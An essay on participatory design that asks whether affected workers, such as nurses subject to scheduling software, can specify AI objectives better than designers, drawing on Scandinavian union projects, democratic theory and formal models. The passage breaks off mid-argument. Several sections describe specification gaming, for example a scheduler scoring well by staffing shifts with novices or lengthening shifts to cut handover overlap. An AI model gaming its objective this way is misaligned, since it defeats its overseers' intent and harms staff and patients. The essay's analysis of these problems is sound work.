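# Participatory design and the objectives of AI systems: can affected workers specify them better than designers?

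## The tradition, the problem of objectives and what "better" means

Participatory design gives the people who will work with a system, or whom it will affect, a share in the decisions about its design. It grew out of projects that Scandinavian researchers and trade unions ran together in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices. Machine learning has given the tradition a new problem, because a learned system gets its behaviour from training or optimisation rather than from rules a programmer writes line by line. People instead write an objective, a statement of what counts as doing well, and the optimisation will follow a poor objective as closely as a good one. Developers, vendors or managers usually write it. Whether the affected workers (the people whose tasks, hours, pay, skill or jobs the system changes) could specify it better is an open question,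 and the answer depends a good deal on what "better" means.

### A rota that fills shifts at least cost

Take a hospital ward with thirty nurses. A head nurse used to draw up the rota, the schedule of who works when, by hand. The hospital now has a system that does it. The system learns from past records to predict how busy each shift will be, and it learns over many thousands of trial rotas which assignments bring down a single number:

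$$C = aH + bA + cU$$

*H* is the number of hours the hospital pays its own nurses for, *A* is the number it buys from a staffing agency, and *U* is the number of posts left empty. The multipliers *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each counts. The rota must also follow a few hard rules, such as that nobody works two shifts at once. Nothing else affects the result. If one nurse has to collect her child on Tuesdays, and neither the formula nor the rules account for it, two rotas that differ only in her Tuesday shifts get the same score.

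The ward is imaginary, but *A Nurse Staffing and Scheduling Problem with Bounded Flexibility and Demand Uncertainty* (2025) describes the technique, in which neural networks start from an initial schedule and choose changes to it one at a time. Scheduling software has also become the subject of a labour dispute at the American hospital chain HCA Healthcare, which uses a scheduler called Timpani. Twenter (2026), in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, reported nurses' complaints that Timpani ignores their shift preferences. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, open with a composite nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who asked not to work a shift but worked it anyway because she could find nobody able to override the AI scheduler. HCA nurses called a protest in Tampa for December 2, 2026, and according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest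 use of Palantir app* (2026), they believe the aim is to cut staffing. HCA Healthcare quotes a nurse coordinator who finds preferences easier to enter with Timpani, and Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired, gives HCA's reply that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions. These complaints and replies don't settle whether the fault lies in the objective, in the staffing budget or with the managers who approve the schedules.

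### The Scandinavian tradition

The early union projects, from NJMF in Norway to the later UTOPIA, aimed at more than better software. *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) recounts that the first of them studied what computers did to work, prepared courses and teaching material for union members, and worked on agreements to regulate how employers brought in new technology. The researchers sided with the unions and tried to increase their knowledge and bargaining strength, which is why this early form is called the collective resource approach. They also found that the construction of a new production planning system at a Norwegian factory made more overtime inevitable, which reads like an early case of a bad objective.

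One of the working principles that came out of this is mutual learning, in which designers learn how people actually do the work and workers learn what the technology could do. On the ward, developers might learn from the nurses that a quiet-looking Friday evening needs somebody experienced because of late discharges, and the nurses might learn that a forecast could warn them of those Fridays three weeks ahead.

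Designers in this tradition also prefer mock-ups and prototypes to abstract specifications, because skilled workers can express much of what they know only when they have something to react to. A nurse may be unable to say how much continuity of care should count against weekend cover, but she will probably be quick to spot several problems in a draft of next month's rota.

The last principle is that workers have a moral right to a say in the tools that change their work. If so, there is a reason to make a rota with the nurses even when it is no better than the vendor's. Bødker and Kyng complain that later projects kept the workshops but largely dropped the politics, so that users contributed ideas and had little control over the result. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) applies the older principles to machine learning.

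### Where people set the objective

An objective, in the sense that matters here, is whatever the developers train or run the system to score well on. It may be a reward function, a prediction target, a weighted sum, a scoring rubric or a set of written principles, and it includes any constraints. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use a common mathematical form, in which the reward for a course of action ξ is

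$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The vector φ lists the features the designer has decided to measure, and *w* gives each its weight. The rota's cost formula has the same form, with hours, agency hours and empty posts as its features. But the formula is only one of the places where somebody decides what the system will pursue.

The developers have to choose early what the forecasting part should predict. If they train it to predict how many nurses worked each shift in past years, it will reproduce the hospital's past staffing, including the months when the ward was understaffed. Predicting how many nurses the patients needed would be better, but somebody would have to define that need.

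The choice of features determines what an objective can take into account, and a feature's name can mislead. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (2025) uses a nurse-scheduling problem in which every combination of nurse, day and shift has preference values. Those values may represent the nurse's wishes, the hospital's, the patients', or simply costs. A rota system can therefore have a "preference" term without including any nurse's preferences.

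Weights are often the most consequential choice, though they look like a technical detail. One nurse-rostering benchmark sets penalties of 1, 2 or 3 for going against a nurse's request, depending on its strength, and 100 for understaffing. *ASTOR* (2026) points out that the original authors chose these numbers and that other numbers would fit the same order of importance. Those other numbers would produce different rotas. With penalties of 3 and 100, breaking as many as 33 of the strongest requests to fill one gap still lowers the total penalty. If the 3 is raised to 40, the order of importance stays the same, but the limit falls to two requests.

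*Unexplored dimension of shift work* links "quick returns", late shifts followed by early ones with under 11 hours' rest between, to fatigue, poor sleep and stress among nurses. If quick returns only carry a penalty, the system can still schedule them when the saving is large enough, whereas a constraint forbids them however large the saving.

Training examples matter wherever a system learns by imitation. If the previous head nurse always gave Christmas nights to the newest recruits, a system that copies the old rotas will do the same. If people or a language model grade sample rotas, the grading rubric is also part of the objective. The objective can also change after launch. *MAPLE* (2026) includes a synthetic scheduling task in which fairness becomes more important after a staff survey and the fairness penalty rises by 8. In a real hospital, somebody would have to decide how much to raise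 the penalty based on the survey.

That last step is an example of elicitation, which means any procedure for drawing out people's judgements in a form that a system can use. Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) show in *Balancing the rota* how it can produce weights. They asked 1,449 registered nurses in the UK to make twelve choices, each between two hypothetical jobs that differed in shift length, predictability, shift requests, weekends off, night work and pay. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choices. Working only nights scored −1.113 against working no nights, and having no whole weekend off scored −0.790 against having at least two a month. Dividing these scores by the coefficient for pay implies that nurses would want about 29% more pay to work only nights and about 21% more to give up free weekends.

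Numbers like these could go almost directly into a rota's objective, but they have limits. Only 2.9% of the nurses sent the survey completed it, their average age was nearly 50, preferences differed by age and by whether the nurse currently worked shifts, and patients were not involved in the research. The researchers also chose the six features that nurses could trade off, though they based them partly on interviews with nurses and managers. So nurses can supply the weights without having a say in which features are weighted.

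### Proxies and specification gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. The rota's *U*, the count of empty posts, is a proxy for safe care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward that a designer writes down from the true reward she has in mind, and they assume that designers are fallible. A designer can leave something out of the proxy, as the rota's formula leaves out rest between shifts. A system can also score well on the stated objective while failing its purpose, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect more.

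On the ward, a system could game its objective simply by filling a shift with six newly qualified nurses, who count as six filled posts whatever their experience. Shift length is a subtler, real example. *Association between 12‐hr shifts and nursing resource use in an acute hospital* describes the traditional pattern, in which an eight-hour early shift starts at about 7 a.m. and a late shift starts at 1.30 p.m. Nurses use the hour and a half of overlap to hand over their patients. Switching to two long shifts a day removes that overlap without changing the ratio of nurses to patients. With six nurses on each shift, the ward saves nine paid hours a day, so a system minimising *C* would favour long shifts, while *U* would stay the same.

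Care may not stay the same, however. *Cross-sectional examination of the association between shift length and hospital nurses* found that nurses on shifts of 12 hours or more reported more necessary care left undone, although shift length did not predict the ward's overall safety rating once the analysis accounted for staffing levels and overtime. *Nurses’ 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations* adds that no empirical study had yet verified the claimed efficiency savings. The nurse-to-patient ratio is a decent proxy for safe care as long as the hours it counts are much alike. It becomes a worse proxy once a system starts saving money by changing the kind of hours nurses work. Hospitals began doing this without machine learning in the late 1970s, when they started adopting 12-hour shifts. A learned system would just search for such savings more thoroughly, and on every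 ward at once.

### The case for letting designers write it

The usual alternative is designer-written requirements, in which developers, vendors or managers write the objective and the affected workers have no share in the decision. This is usual for good reasons. It is quick, and one author can keep the weights consistent with each other, whereas a meeting of thirty nurses might easily adopt promises about Christmas that no rota can satisfy. Designers know which quantities the software can measure and how a harmless-looking term might create a loophole. They also answer to an employer or client, and on the ward the hospital has to pay the wages, obey working-time law and answer for harm to patients.

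Competent designers also learn from the staff who know the work. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026) describes a system used by a municipal water utility. Its developers set the weights through repeated trial runs, consulting the employee who prepares the rosters. They weighted fairness measures much more heavily than lesser preferences and kept the final values once operational staff judged the rosters acceptable. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes a similar process in a Japanese hospital with 19 wards. The developers there used feedback to add missing constraints and remove redundant ones, and they recognise that head nurses have implicit as well as explicit knowledge of scheduling.

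The fair comparison is therefore between consultation and a shared decision. At the water utility, the expert the developers consulted on the weights was the person who makes the roster, who may see it differently from the people who work it. The objective includes targets for managers' preferences but no active penalty for overriding a requested day off, although a system can also protect requests with a hard rule. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) uses one objective to measure service shortages and another to combine operational burden with fairness. The stated reason for separating them is that they represent "different managerial concerns". This is a reasonable way to build a scheduler, but it treats fairness between nurses as something for managers to balance.

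### Better for whom

People who say that workers would write a more faithful objective can mean at least three things. They may mean faithful to the workers' own considered interests, which for nurses are what they would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. They may mean faithful to good performance of the work as skilled practitioners understand it. Or they may mean faithful to the interests of everyone affected, which on a ward includes patients, families, other staff and whoever pays the bill. These often coincide. A rota that exhausts nurses, for example, is bad by all three standards. But they can also conflict, and there is some evidence from rotas of how.

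Many hospital wards in Finland have adopted software for participatory scheduling. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* contrasts this with the traditional method, in which the head nurse writes the schedule and staff have limited influence. With the software, employees enter the shifts they want under rules the ward has agreed and negotiate changes, and the head nurse approves the result. *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022) followed 16,488 hospital employees from 2015 to 2019, of whom 6,143 started using the software. Compared with the others, those employees began working somewhat more weekends, more weeks of over 48 hours and more shifts of over 12 hours. By the third year they were also taking 0.8 more days of short sickness absence a year,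 a rise of 22%.

Turunen and colleagues suggest that staff compressed their hours to get longer stretches of free time. The schedules probably served the nurses' immediate wishes better, but were slightly worse for their health. The evidence of harm is limited. Over the whole period, short absences rose by an average of only 0.2 days, the third-year figure is based on the employees who started in 2017, and an earlier study by the same group had found less sickness absence on participating wards. The nurses were also choosing shifts rather than writing an objective. The effects were smaller among employees who also used a tool that flagged unhealthy patterns in their schedules, which roughly illustrates the difference between a wish and a considered interest.

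Nurses' judgement about long shifts also conflicts with some of the evidence about patients. *Nurses’ experiences and preferences around shift patterns*, a review, found that nurses consistently see the extra handovers that come with short shifts as a danger, because information gets lost. On that view, a ward with long shifts does its job better. Dall'Ora, Ejebu and colleagues (2023), in *Nursing 12-Hour Shifts and Patient Incidents in Mental Health and Community Hospitals*, linked rosters to incident reports on 49 English wards and found that patient incidents rose sharply on days when more than about 70% of shifts were long. The result is fragile, since the effect at very high shares of long shifts disappeared when they left out one ward with unusual figures. Still, nurses could be right about handovers and wrong about the overall effect of long shifts on patients, because a nurse's tiredness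 at hour eleven is harder to notice than a botched handover.

The same conflicts would arise if the nurses on the imaginary ward rewrote its objective. The entries below are guesses about that ward, informed by the studies above where they apply.

| Change to the objective | Nurses' considered interests | The work as skilled nurses judge it | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward long shifts and long breaks | Mixed: more free days, more fatigue | Better: fewer handovers | Possibly worse for patients |
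| Give senior nurses every weekend off | Better for seniors, worse for juniors | Worse: little experience on the ward at weekends | Worse for weekend patients |
| Keep each patient with the same few nurses | Worse: less choice of shifts | Better: nurses know their patients | Better for patients, at a higher cost |

The second row also shows that "the workers" may not all have the same interests. Whoever speaks for the nurses will have to choose between some of their interests.

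### Content and acceptance

Suppose the ward adopts the nurses' objective and a year later fewer of them have resigned. Two effects could explain this. The content effect is the part of participation's benefit that comes from a different and better specification. For example, nurses may sleep more because the rota now leaves eleven hours between shifts. The acceptance effect is the part that comes from people supporting a system because they had a say in it, whatever the specification contains. Elmqvist and colleagues write that Scandinavian workers' influence over new technology meant less resistance to it, which the acceptance effect alone could produce.

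To separate the two, an experimenter would need wards that took part and wards that did not, and would have to use the nurses' objective in some of each and the vendor's in the rest. Few workplaces would accept this, partly because half the nurses who took part would see their objective go unused. Most of the evidence is less direct. Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026), in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling*, surveyed 248 nurses and care staff at two Swedish hospitals and took their actual hours from hospital records. Support in the scheduling process and a sense of personal influence predicted satisfaction with working hours and how often people thought about leaving. The researchers found only limited evidence that the way a workplace ran the process made schedules healthier.

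Acceptance probably explains some of this. But a shift that fits round a school run also improves the rota itself, and a count of long weeks and short rests won't capture that improvement. The survey also covered only one point in time and had a 29% response rate, so contented staff may simply have reported more influence.

Acceptance has practical value, since a rota also fails if nurses swap their way out of it. But acceptance doesn't show that the nurses specified a better objective than the vendor would have. A hospital might gain much of that acceptance by holding meetings without changing the objective, at least until the nurses compared the new rota with the old one. A fall in resignations is therefore weak evidence about the objective, and it doesn't show how the rota affects patients.

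## Arguments from knowledge, rights and interests

People who want workers to write the objective argue from what workers know, the rights of people who live under a system, and the harm to workers when an objective is wrong, as well as from satisfaction surveys and resignation rates. These arguments often appear together, but they support different arrangements. For example, a hospital could draw on everything its nurses know without giving them a vote. It could also give them a vote without expecting this to improve the rota.

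### Skill that its holders cannot state

Skilled people can do much more than they can explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called what they cannot explain tacit knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used a similar idea to criticise expert systems, programs built from rules that developers collected by interviewing specialists. They argued that beginners follow rules, while experts mostly recognise what kind of situation they are in. The rules experts recite in an interview may therefore have little to do with how they work.

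Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* applied this to the design of computer systems. Ehn borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison between knowing how high Mont Blanc is, knowing how people use the word "game", and knowing how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it, but nobody can state how a clarinet sounds. The typographers Ehn had worked with, who laid out newspaper pages, could tell him the names of their tools and the order in which they placed text, headline and picture. But they had to pick up the knife to explain how to handle it, and they could convey what makes a good layout only through good and bad examples.

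Ehn also took over Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, an activity in which words and actions get their meaning from a shared practice. People know the rules of such a game if they can act in ways the other players recognise as right, even if no one can state the rules. A designer who has only learnt the words "galley" and "spread" from an interview can't yet do this. Ehn reports that requirement specifications built from interviews did not work well with the typographers, and that the work went better once the typographers could handle mock-ups. He was describing his own project and had no comparison group, but his account fits what the Dreyfuses would have predicted.

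Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

- Good work depends partly on know-how that skilled workers use but cannot fully state.
- Designers who work from descriptions get only what somebody has stated.
- So a designer's objective leaves out part of what makes the work good, and an objective made by the workers would leave out less.

If knowing what makes a good page "defies formal description", as Ehn puts it, then typographers can't write it into a weighted sum any more than he can. Ehn even thinks practical understanding would become something totally different if anyone turned it into statements. On the strongest reading, this means no written objective can contain the skill, whoever writes it. Workers may be worse placed than a patient outsider to describe their own standards, because people who try to do so in the abstract tend to repeat official policy or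 rationalise. A head nurse might sincerely report that she shares out weekends equally when her old rotas show that she doesn't.

The usual reply is that workers can judge examples, compare outcomes and correct prototypes without stating the rule. This reasoning also lies behind the tradition's preference for mock-ups. Ehn's account of knowledge allows it, since for him knowing a practice means recognising when somebody has done a thing correctly. The reply is stronger now than when he wrote, because a learned system can find a pattern in labelled examples, whereas an expert system needed the rule in words. This removes part of the obstacle that the Dreyfuses described.

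### Editors and a chatbot

In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) describe trying this kind of elicitation while helping a Nordic online encyclopedia build a chatbot that answers questions from its articles. At a first workshop in late 2025, four senior editors found the prototype's tone too formal for a general audience but could not describe the right tone precisely enough for developers to use.

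For a second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers collected 20 answers that the prototype had given to real users. Four senior editors, three of them from the first workshop, each picked three answers and edited them as they would any other text. Most of their corrections concerned content. An answer about a form of neurodivergence contained nothing false, but the editors thought it left out so much that it could reinforce a prejudice. A user who asked about train departures got a history of the stations before learning that an encyclopedia chatbot was the wrong place to ask.

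The researchers then showed the editors four answers deliberately generated in the wrong style, including one full of emojis and another in the voice of a middle-school pupil's friend. The editors now had to base every edit on a rule the group had already agreed, or write a new rule if none fitted. They reacted strongly to the answers and ruled out addressing the reader directly, guessing at what the reader knows, and using figurative language. Style had come up at both earlier stages, but no one had stated these limits. The group finished with five values and twelve rules, and the chatbot's answers changed from a conversational style to an impersonal one that opens with a summary.

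That is good evidence that bad examples draw out standards which direct questions miss, but much weaker evidence that the resulting objective is better than one the developers would have written, because Enni and colleagues did not compare the two. They call the standard an approximation and a starting point, which seems right. One of the five values is to provide appropriate context, and a model that follows it still has to determine what context is appropriate. The editors were supplying that judgement.

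Examples also leave a worker's reasons ambiguous. Suppose a nurse rejects a draft rota that puts two newly qualified colleagues on a Friday evening and accepts one that puts them on a Tuesday. She may object to inexperience on busy shifts, to that particular pair, or to Fridays without a certain senior nurse. The system has to infer which, and a mistake may go unnoticed until August, when half the ward is on holiday. If the software doesn't record experience, the system can't learn to weigh it from any number of rejected drafts, and will attribute her objection to something it does record, such as Friday evenings. Asking her to compare pairs of drafts narrows the possibilities but doesn't add the missing feature.

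People also can't recognise what an example doesn't show. Nurses may miss a small rise in patient incidents caused by long shifts if it is spread over a year, and editors can't see how ten thousand answers affect public belief. A statistician with the records may know more about these effects than any practitioner, but she can't give the system the practitioner's feel for a layout or a shift. An objective for the ward would need both the statistician's knowledge and the nurses'.

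It is also hard to tell skill from habit. The editors' standard turned out closer to the rules for ordinary encyclopedia articles than the researchers had expected. Enni and colleagues take this as a sign that the workshop reached the editors' real values. They may be right, but people who have edited articles for years might also apply those rules to a medium that doesn't need them. Ehn similarly concedes that attention to traditional skill may hinder really revolutionary designs, although he thinks few designs are revolutionary. Settling the question for the encyclopedia would require having readers use chatbots built to rival standards.

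Even where the argument from knowledge succeeds, it supports less than its defenders usually want. A vendor could pay four editors for two days, collect their corrections and keep every decision for itself. It would then have most of the knowledge without any participation. Enni and colleagues object to this, partly on moral grounds, and warn that developers can use participants as a source of data, aggregating and interpreting their judgements as they like.

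### A right to share in the decision

The argument from rights starts from the moral premise that people should share in decisions that govern or seriously affect their lives. Choosing an objective is such a decision, because on the ward it determines who works nights. The nurses should therefore share in choosing it.

In workplaces the older name for this is industrial democracy. Ehn starts from the democratic ideal that everyone should take part equally in decisions about their own life, and objects that in practice it has little force inside factories and offices. There, owners decide what technology to buy, how to organise production, how to plan and control the work, and how much choice each person has over tools and pace. A learned system's objective can affect all of these. Ehn counts democratic participation as one of the purposes of design, alongside productivity and product quality.

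Political philosophers call the moral premise the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray state it as the claim that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. They trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the principle in 1970 for government decisions. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he acknowledged that it had awkward results. For example, people who pay more tax might deserve more votes, and Latin Americans might deserve a vote in United States elections because the results affect them.

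In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, a much-cited 2007 article, Goodin argued that the people a decision affects depend on what gets decided, so nobody can use the effects to choose the deciders in advance. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and accepted that this would in principle give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. The hospital has the same problem, because it can't know whom the rota system will affect until somebody has written its objective, and the all-affected principle was meant to establish who should write it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to do its original job of drawing a boundary around the people who decide.

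A workplace doesn't need to settle exactly who counts as affected, however, because nurses who work the rota every week are affected on any reading. An employer would more likely dispute whether the principle applies to it at all. Dahl and Goodin wrote about governments, and an employee, unlike most citizens, has agreed to the relationship and can resign. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume nevertheless extend the principle to companies and other organisations. Their view is more plausible when the nurse works for the only hospital in town, since she can't easily resign. In any case, she agreed to a job and a wage, and probably never saw the weights in the scheduling formula.

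The narrower all-subjected principle, which holds that people who must obey a set of rules should have a say in them, fits workers better. It gives nurses a claim that patients lack, because a nurse must turn up for the shift the system assigns, whereas a patient only feels the consequences. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best account of what it is to be subject to a law. They suggest treating the principle as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. If the same holds for workplaces, patients have a claim too. The rights argument then supports giving workers a share in specifying the system's objectives, but not the sole authorship that some defenders of worker specification seem to have in mind.

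The size of each person's share in the decision is also unsettled. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives a person more voting weight the more strongly the decision affects her relative to others. They compare it with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. Under that proposal, a nurse with small children could use most of hers on the rota and ignore the choice of bandages. The first rule is harder to apply on a ward, because it requires comparing the rota's effect on a nurse, who lives with it for years, with its effect on a patient, who lives with it for a week but might die because of it. It would also give a lot of weight to workers who stand to lose their jobs, whose judgement of the system is open to obvious doubt.

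The nurses would still have a claim to a say even if their objective were slightly worse than the vendor's, just as citizens keep the vote after electing a poor government. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, gives the intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without it they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* bases the entitlement on people's interests in developing and governing themselves, not on the accuracy of their judgments. The principle also selects people by their stake rather than their expertise, so it would include a newly hired nurse but not a retired ward sister with forty years' experience of rotas.

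Anyone who accepts the rights argument therefore has a good reason to involve workers, but so far no reason to expect a more faithful objective. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007) makes the relevant distinction for democracy in general, separating the case for it as an impartial way of adding up people's interests from the case for it as a way of reaching correct answers.

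Giving workers real authority may still improve the objective indirectly, by improving the information that goes into it. Ehn, citing the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, writes that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants and they can expect somebody to carry out the results. People who doubt that will keep their best knowledge to themselves or stop coming. Whether authority has this effect is an empirical question, and one that people seldom get to test. Management owned the encyclopedia project, for example, and could override the editors' standard or quietly drop parts of it. Enni and colleagues write that the editors had influence but no power, and they propose making them co-owners, with a standard that nobody can set aside without a formal editorial process.

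### Who bears the costs

The argument from interests starts from the point that a worker may have no special knowledge of good layout and still know what the new system does to her back, her evenings or her pay. Workers bear these burdens and designers don't, and people tend to overlook or discount burdens that fall on others. An objective that workers help to write will therefore give those burdens more weight.

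This is very plausible as a prediction about what gets noticed. Bødker and Kyng recount that at one of the factories in the first Norwegian union project, the shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look up the state of production. A designer could easily miss that problem, which a machine operator would run into on the first morning. But the argument covers two different situations. Sometimes the designer has simply overlooked a problem, and telling her is enough. In other cases the employer knows about the problem and accepts it, perhaps because overtime is cheaper than hiring. Ehn and his colleagues expected many cases of the second kind. They sided with the unions because they rejected the view that conflicts in a company are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

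When the burden on workers is deliberate, they need bargaining power more than they need participatory design workshops. If they win, the objective changes because the burden is distributed differently, and the new objective reflects their interests better almost by definition. There are several reasons to doubt that it will always serve the work itself or everyone affected.

The most philosophical of them concerns whether people's stated wishes reflect even their own interests. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that have shrunk, without the person choosing it, to fit what seems possible. Amartya Sen made a similar point about very poor people, who may report contentment because they have learnt to expect little. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*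 (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Women there earned less than men and never moved up to the better-paid job of moulding bricks. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw this as just how things were.

An objective based faithfully on Jayamma's preferences would have kept her carrying bricks. Nurses on the ward who have worked short-handed for ten years may likewise ask for a rota that spreads the understaffing fairly, and it may not occur to them to ask for more staff. Surveys and choice experiments are particularly prone to this problem because they turn people's existing preferences directly into weights.

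But designers could use this objection to dismiss any inconvenient preference as adapted, and it applies to them too. A vendor that has only sold software to hospital managers may have equally narrow ideas of what a rota could be. A fairer test is to widen the options and see whether the preference changes. If nurses who have visited a ward with eleven hours' rest between shifts start to demand it, their earlier silence was a poor guide. The collective resource approach did something similar by building up workers' knowledge before they set out their demands. *Enacting Utopias* (2026) reports a recent version, in which researchers and a union ran workshops to give 53 union members the skills and knowledge to make demands about AI at work. Nussbaum's own answer was a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, whatever they have learnt to want. In a scheduling system, the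 nearest equivalent would be a hard rule, such as a minimum rest period that staff can't trade away for longer weekends.

Workers' interests can also conflict with those of the people they serve. The encyclopedia's management wanted younger and less educated readers to find the chatbot approachable. The editors were prepared to lose some of those readers to keep the tone, and one thought it fine for an encyclopedia to "require our reader put in some work." No readers took part in the workshops, so nobody there could speak for them at first hand. But the same editors wanted a longer and more careful answer about neurodivergence for the sake of the people it described, who were also absent. Professionals often defend third parties well, but their account of what those people need is second-hand.

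Workers disagree with each other, too. Ehn lists differences of interest and power between skilled and unskilled workers, men and women, and members of different unions, and he notes that new technology tends to expose them in disputes over who may operate it. Unions can settle some of these disputes, but they have hierarchies of their own, and Ehn admits that the gap between the shop floor and central decisions can be huge. The encyclopedia's procedure was to talk through contradictions and, where agreement failed, specify which value came first. Four senior colleagues who train the other editors can do that in an afternoon. A hospital with 3,000 nurses would have to use votes or averages, and aggregation theorems show that every such method has some defect.

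### Specifying one's own replacement

The conflict of interest is greatest when the system would do the worker's job. The people who know the work best then have little reason to describe it well. They may withhold what they know or write an objective that the system can never satisfy. More often, they will probably ask for safeguards that also protect jobs. If radiographers insist that a person must check every scan, they may be right about the risk, afraid of losing their jobs, or both, and designers cannot tell which from the requirement alone.

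Enni and colleagues consider editing perhaps the role most directly threatened by chatbots that summarise knowledge, and the editors in their study produced rules that made the chatbot less like a chatbot. A sceptic could see these rules as self-protection, but they resemble the encyclopedia's own standards for articles, which editors already applied to themselves, and this counts against that suspicion. Where a trade has older written standards, an outsider can use them to check whether workers are demanding more of the machine than they have demanded of each other.

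Designers also have a conflict of interest, because a vendor earns nothing from a hospital that decides it doesn't need the software. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) proposes that participatory designers explore alternatives that don't use AI. If workers are asked only how the system should weight its objectives, they have no say in whether it is adopted, which is the question that matters most to those it would replace.

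How much fear distorts workers' contributions probably depends on what happens to those who lose their jobs. Ehn writes that Scandinavian union federations took a positive view of new technology after the Second World War, despite some local opposition, because they assumed government labour-market policy would make up for the jobs lost. A worker with a guaranteed post or a funded retraining place can safely say which parts of her job a machine could do better. If she has neither, her employer should treat her specification much as it treats the vendor's, as the work of somebody who knows a lot and has something to lose, and have others check it. The employer should still include her, because she knows things the vendor doesn't.

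### A design that is never finished

In all these arguments, people agree on an objective at some point, and the design is then done. Bratteteig and Verne (2018) questioned this in *Does AI make PD obsolete?* They concluded that classic participatory methods can still help with parts of the process, but that AI brings new challenges, all of which arise because AI technologies change unpredictably over time.

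Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, read them as declaring participatory design obsolete, which goes beyond that conclusion. They do set out the difficulties clearly. Designers can't foresee all the effects of a system whose behaviour comes from training data, so they can't explain those effects to the people they are designing with. Participants can't judge a design within a project, because what it does only becomes clear after long use. And where a system learns from use, ordinary work also trains it. A nurse who swaps a shift, for example, may start to worry about what the scheduler is learning from the swap.

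This most weakens the reply that defends the argument from knowledge. Nurses who approve a system after judging sample rotas have approved only how one version behaved on those samples. Their approval doesn't cover new ways the system may later find to score well on the same objective. Many current systems don't retrain during use, but much the same thing happens when a vendor replaces the underlying model.

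Hossain and Ahmed answer that the problem of explanation depends on the method. A nearest-neighbour system, which decides a case by looking at the most similar past cases, is easy to explain. But Bratteteig and Verne were writing about neural networks, as is almost everyone who worries about explanation today. Hossain and Ahmed address the problem of time by proposing alliances between users and management, in which only managers allied with the users can approve a model for deployment. That might protect an agreed design from later interference, but it wouldn't help anyone predict how the system will behave in a year. They had also not yet tested their method.

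Elmqvist and colleagues have a better answer. They say the design of AI systems "cannot be finalized up front", so the people affected have to keep monitoring the systems and renegotiating what counts as acceptable. They limit the proposal largely to systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, because a local community has little hope of influencing how those models are trained. They also describe a Danish project in which high-school teachers and students label the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, then train and test a language model on their labels. The project suggests that people without technical training can learn enough about such systems to argue over their behaviour, although it doesn't show that their models are better. They acknowledge that their commitment to the Scandinavian tradition biases them towards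 participation.

Bratteteig still seems to think participation is worthwhile. Her profile on *Organizers*, a page for a Nordic workshop on participatory design and AI, describes co-design with future users as "even more important" now that the technology can perform different kinds of work tasks. Enni and colleagues would have editors meet regularly to review the chatbot's answers and revise the standard. For the ward, that would mean nurses reviewing the rotas and the weights every few months for as long as the hospital used the software. This is a much larger commitment than a single project, and Ehn reports that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they stopped taking part.

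## Mathematical models of objectives that are incomplete or disputed

Reviewing a rota's objective every few months takes up nurses' time, so it matters how much a better objective is worth. Computer scientists have worked this out for some very simplified cases. In some of their models, the written objective leaves out part of a person's definite aims. In others, people disagree about what the objective should be. None of these models describes a real workplace, but they help identify which facts about a workplace would make participation valuable.

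### An item the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about *L* features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The machine then changes the world step by step, within feasible limits, until the objective is as high as it can go.

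If this process converges, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

On the ward, suppose 100 units of staff time go either to service, *s*, or to rest, *r*, and the true value of a split is

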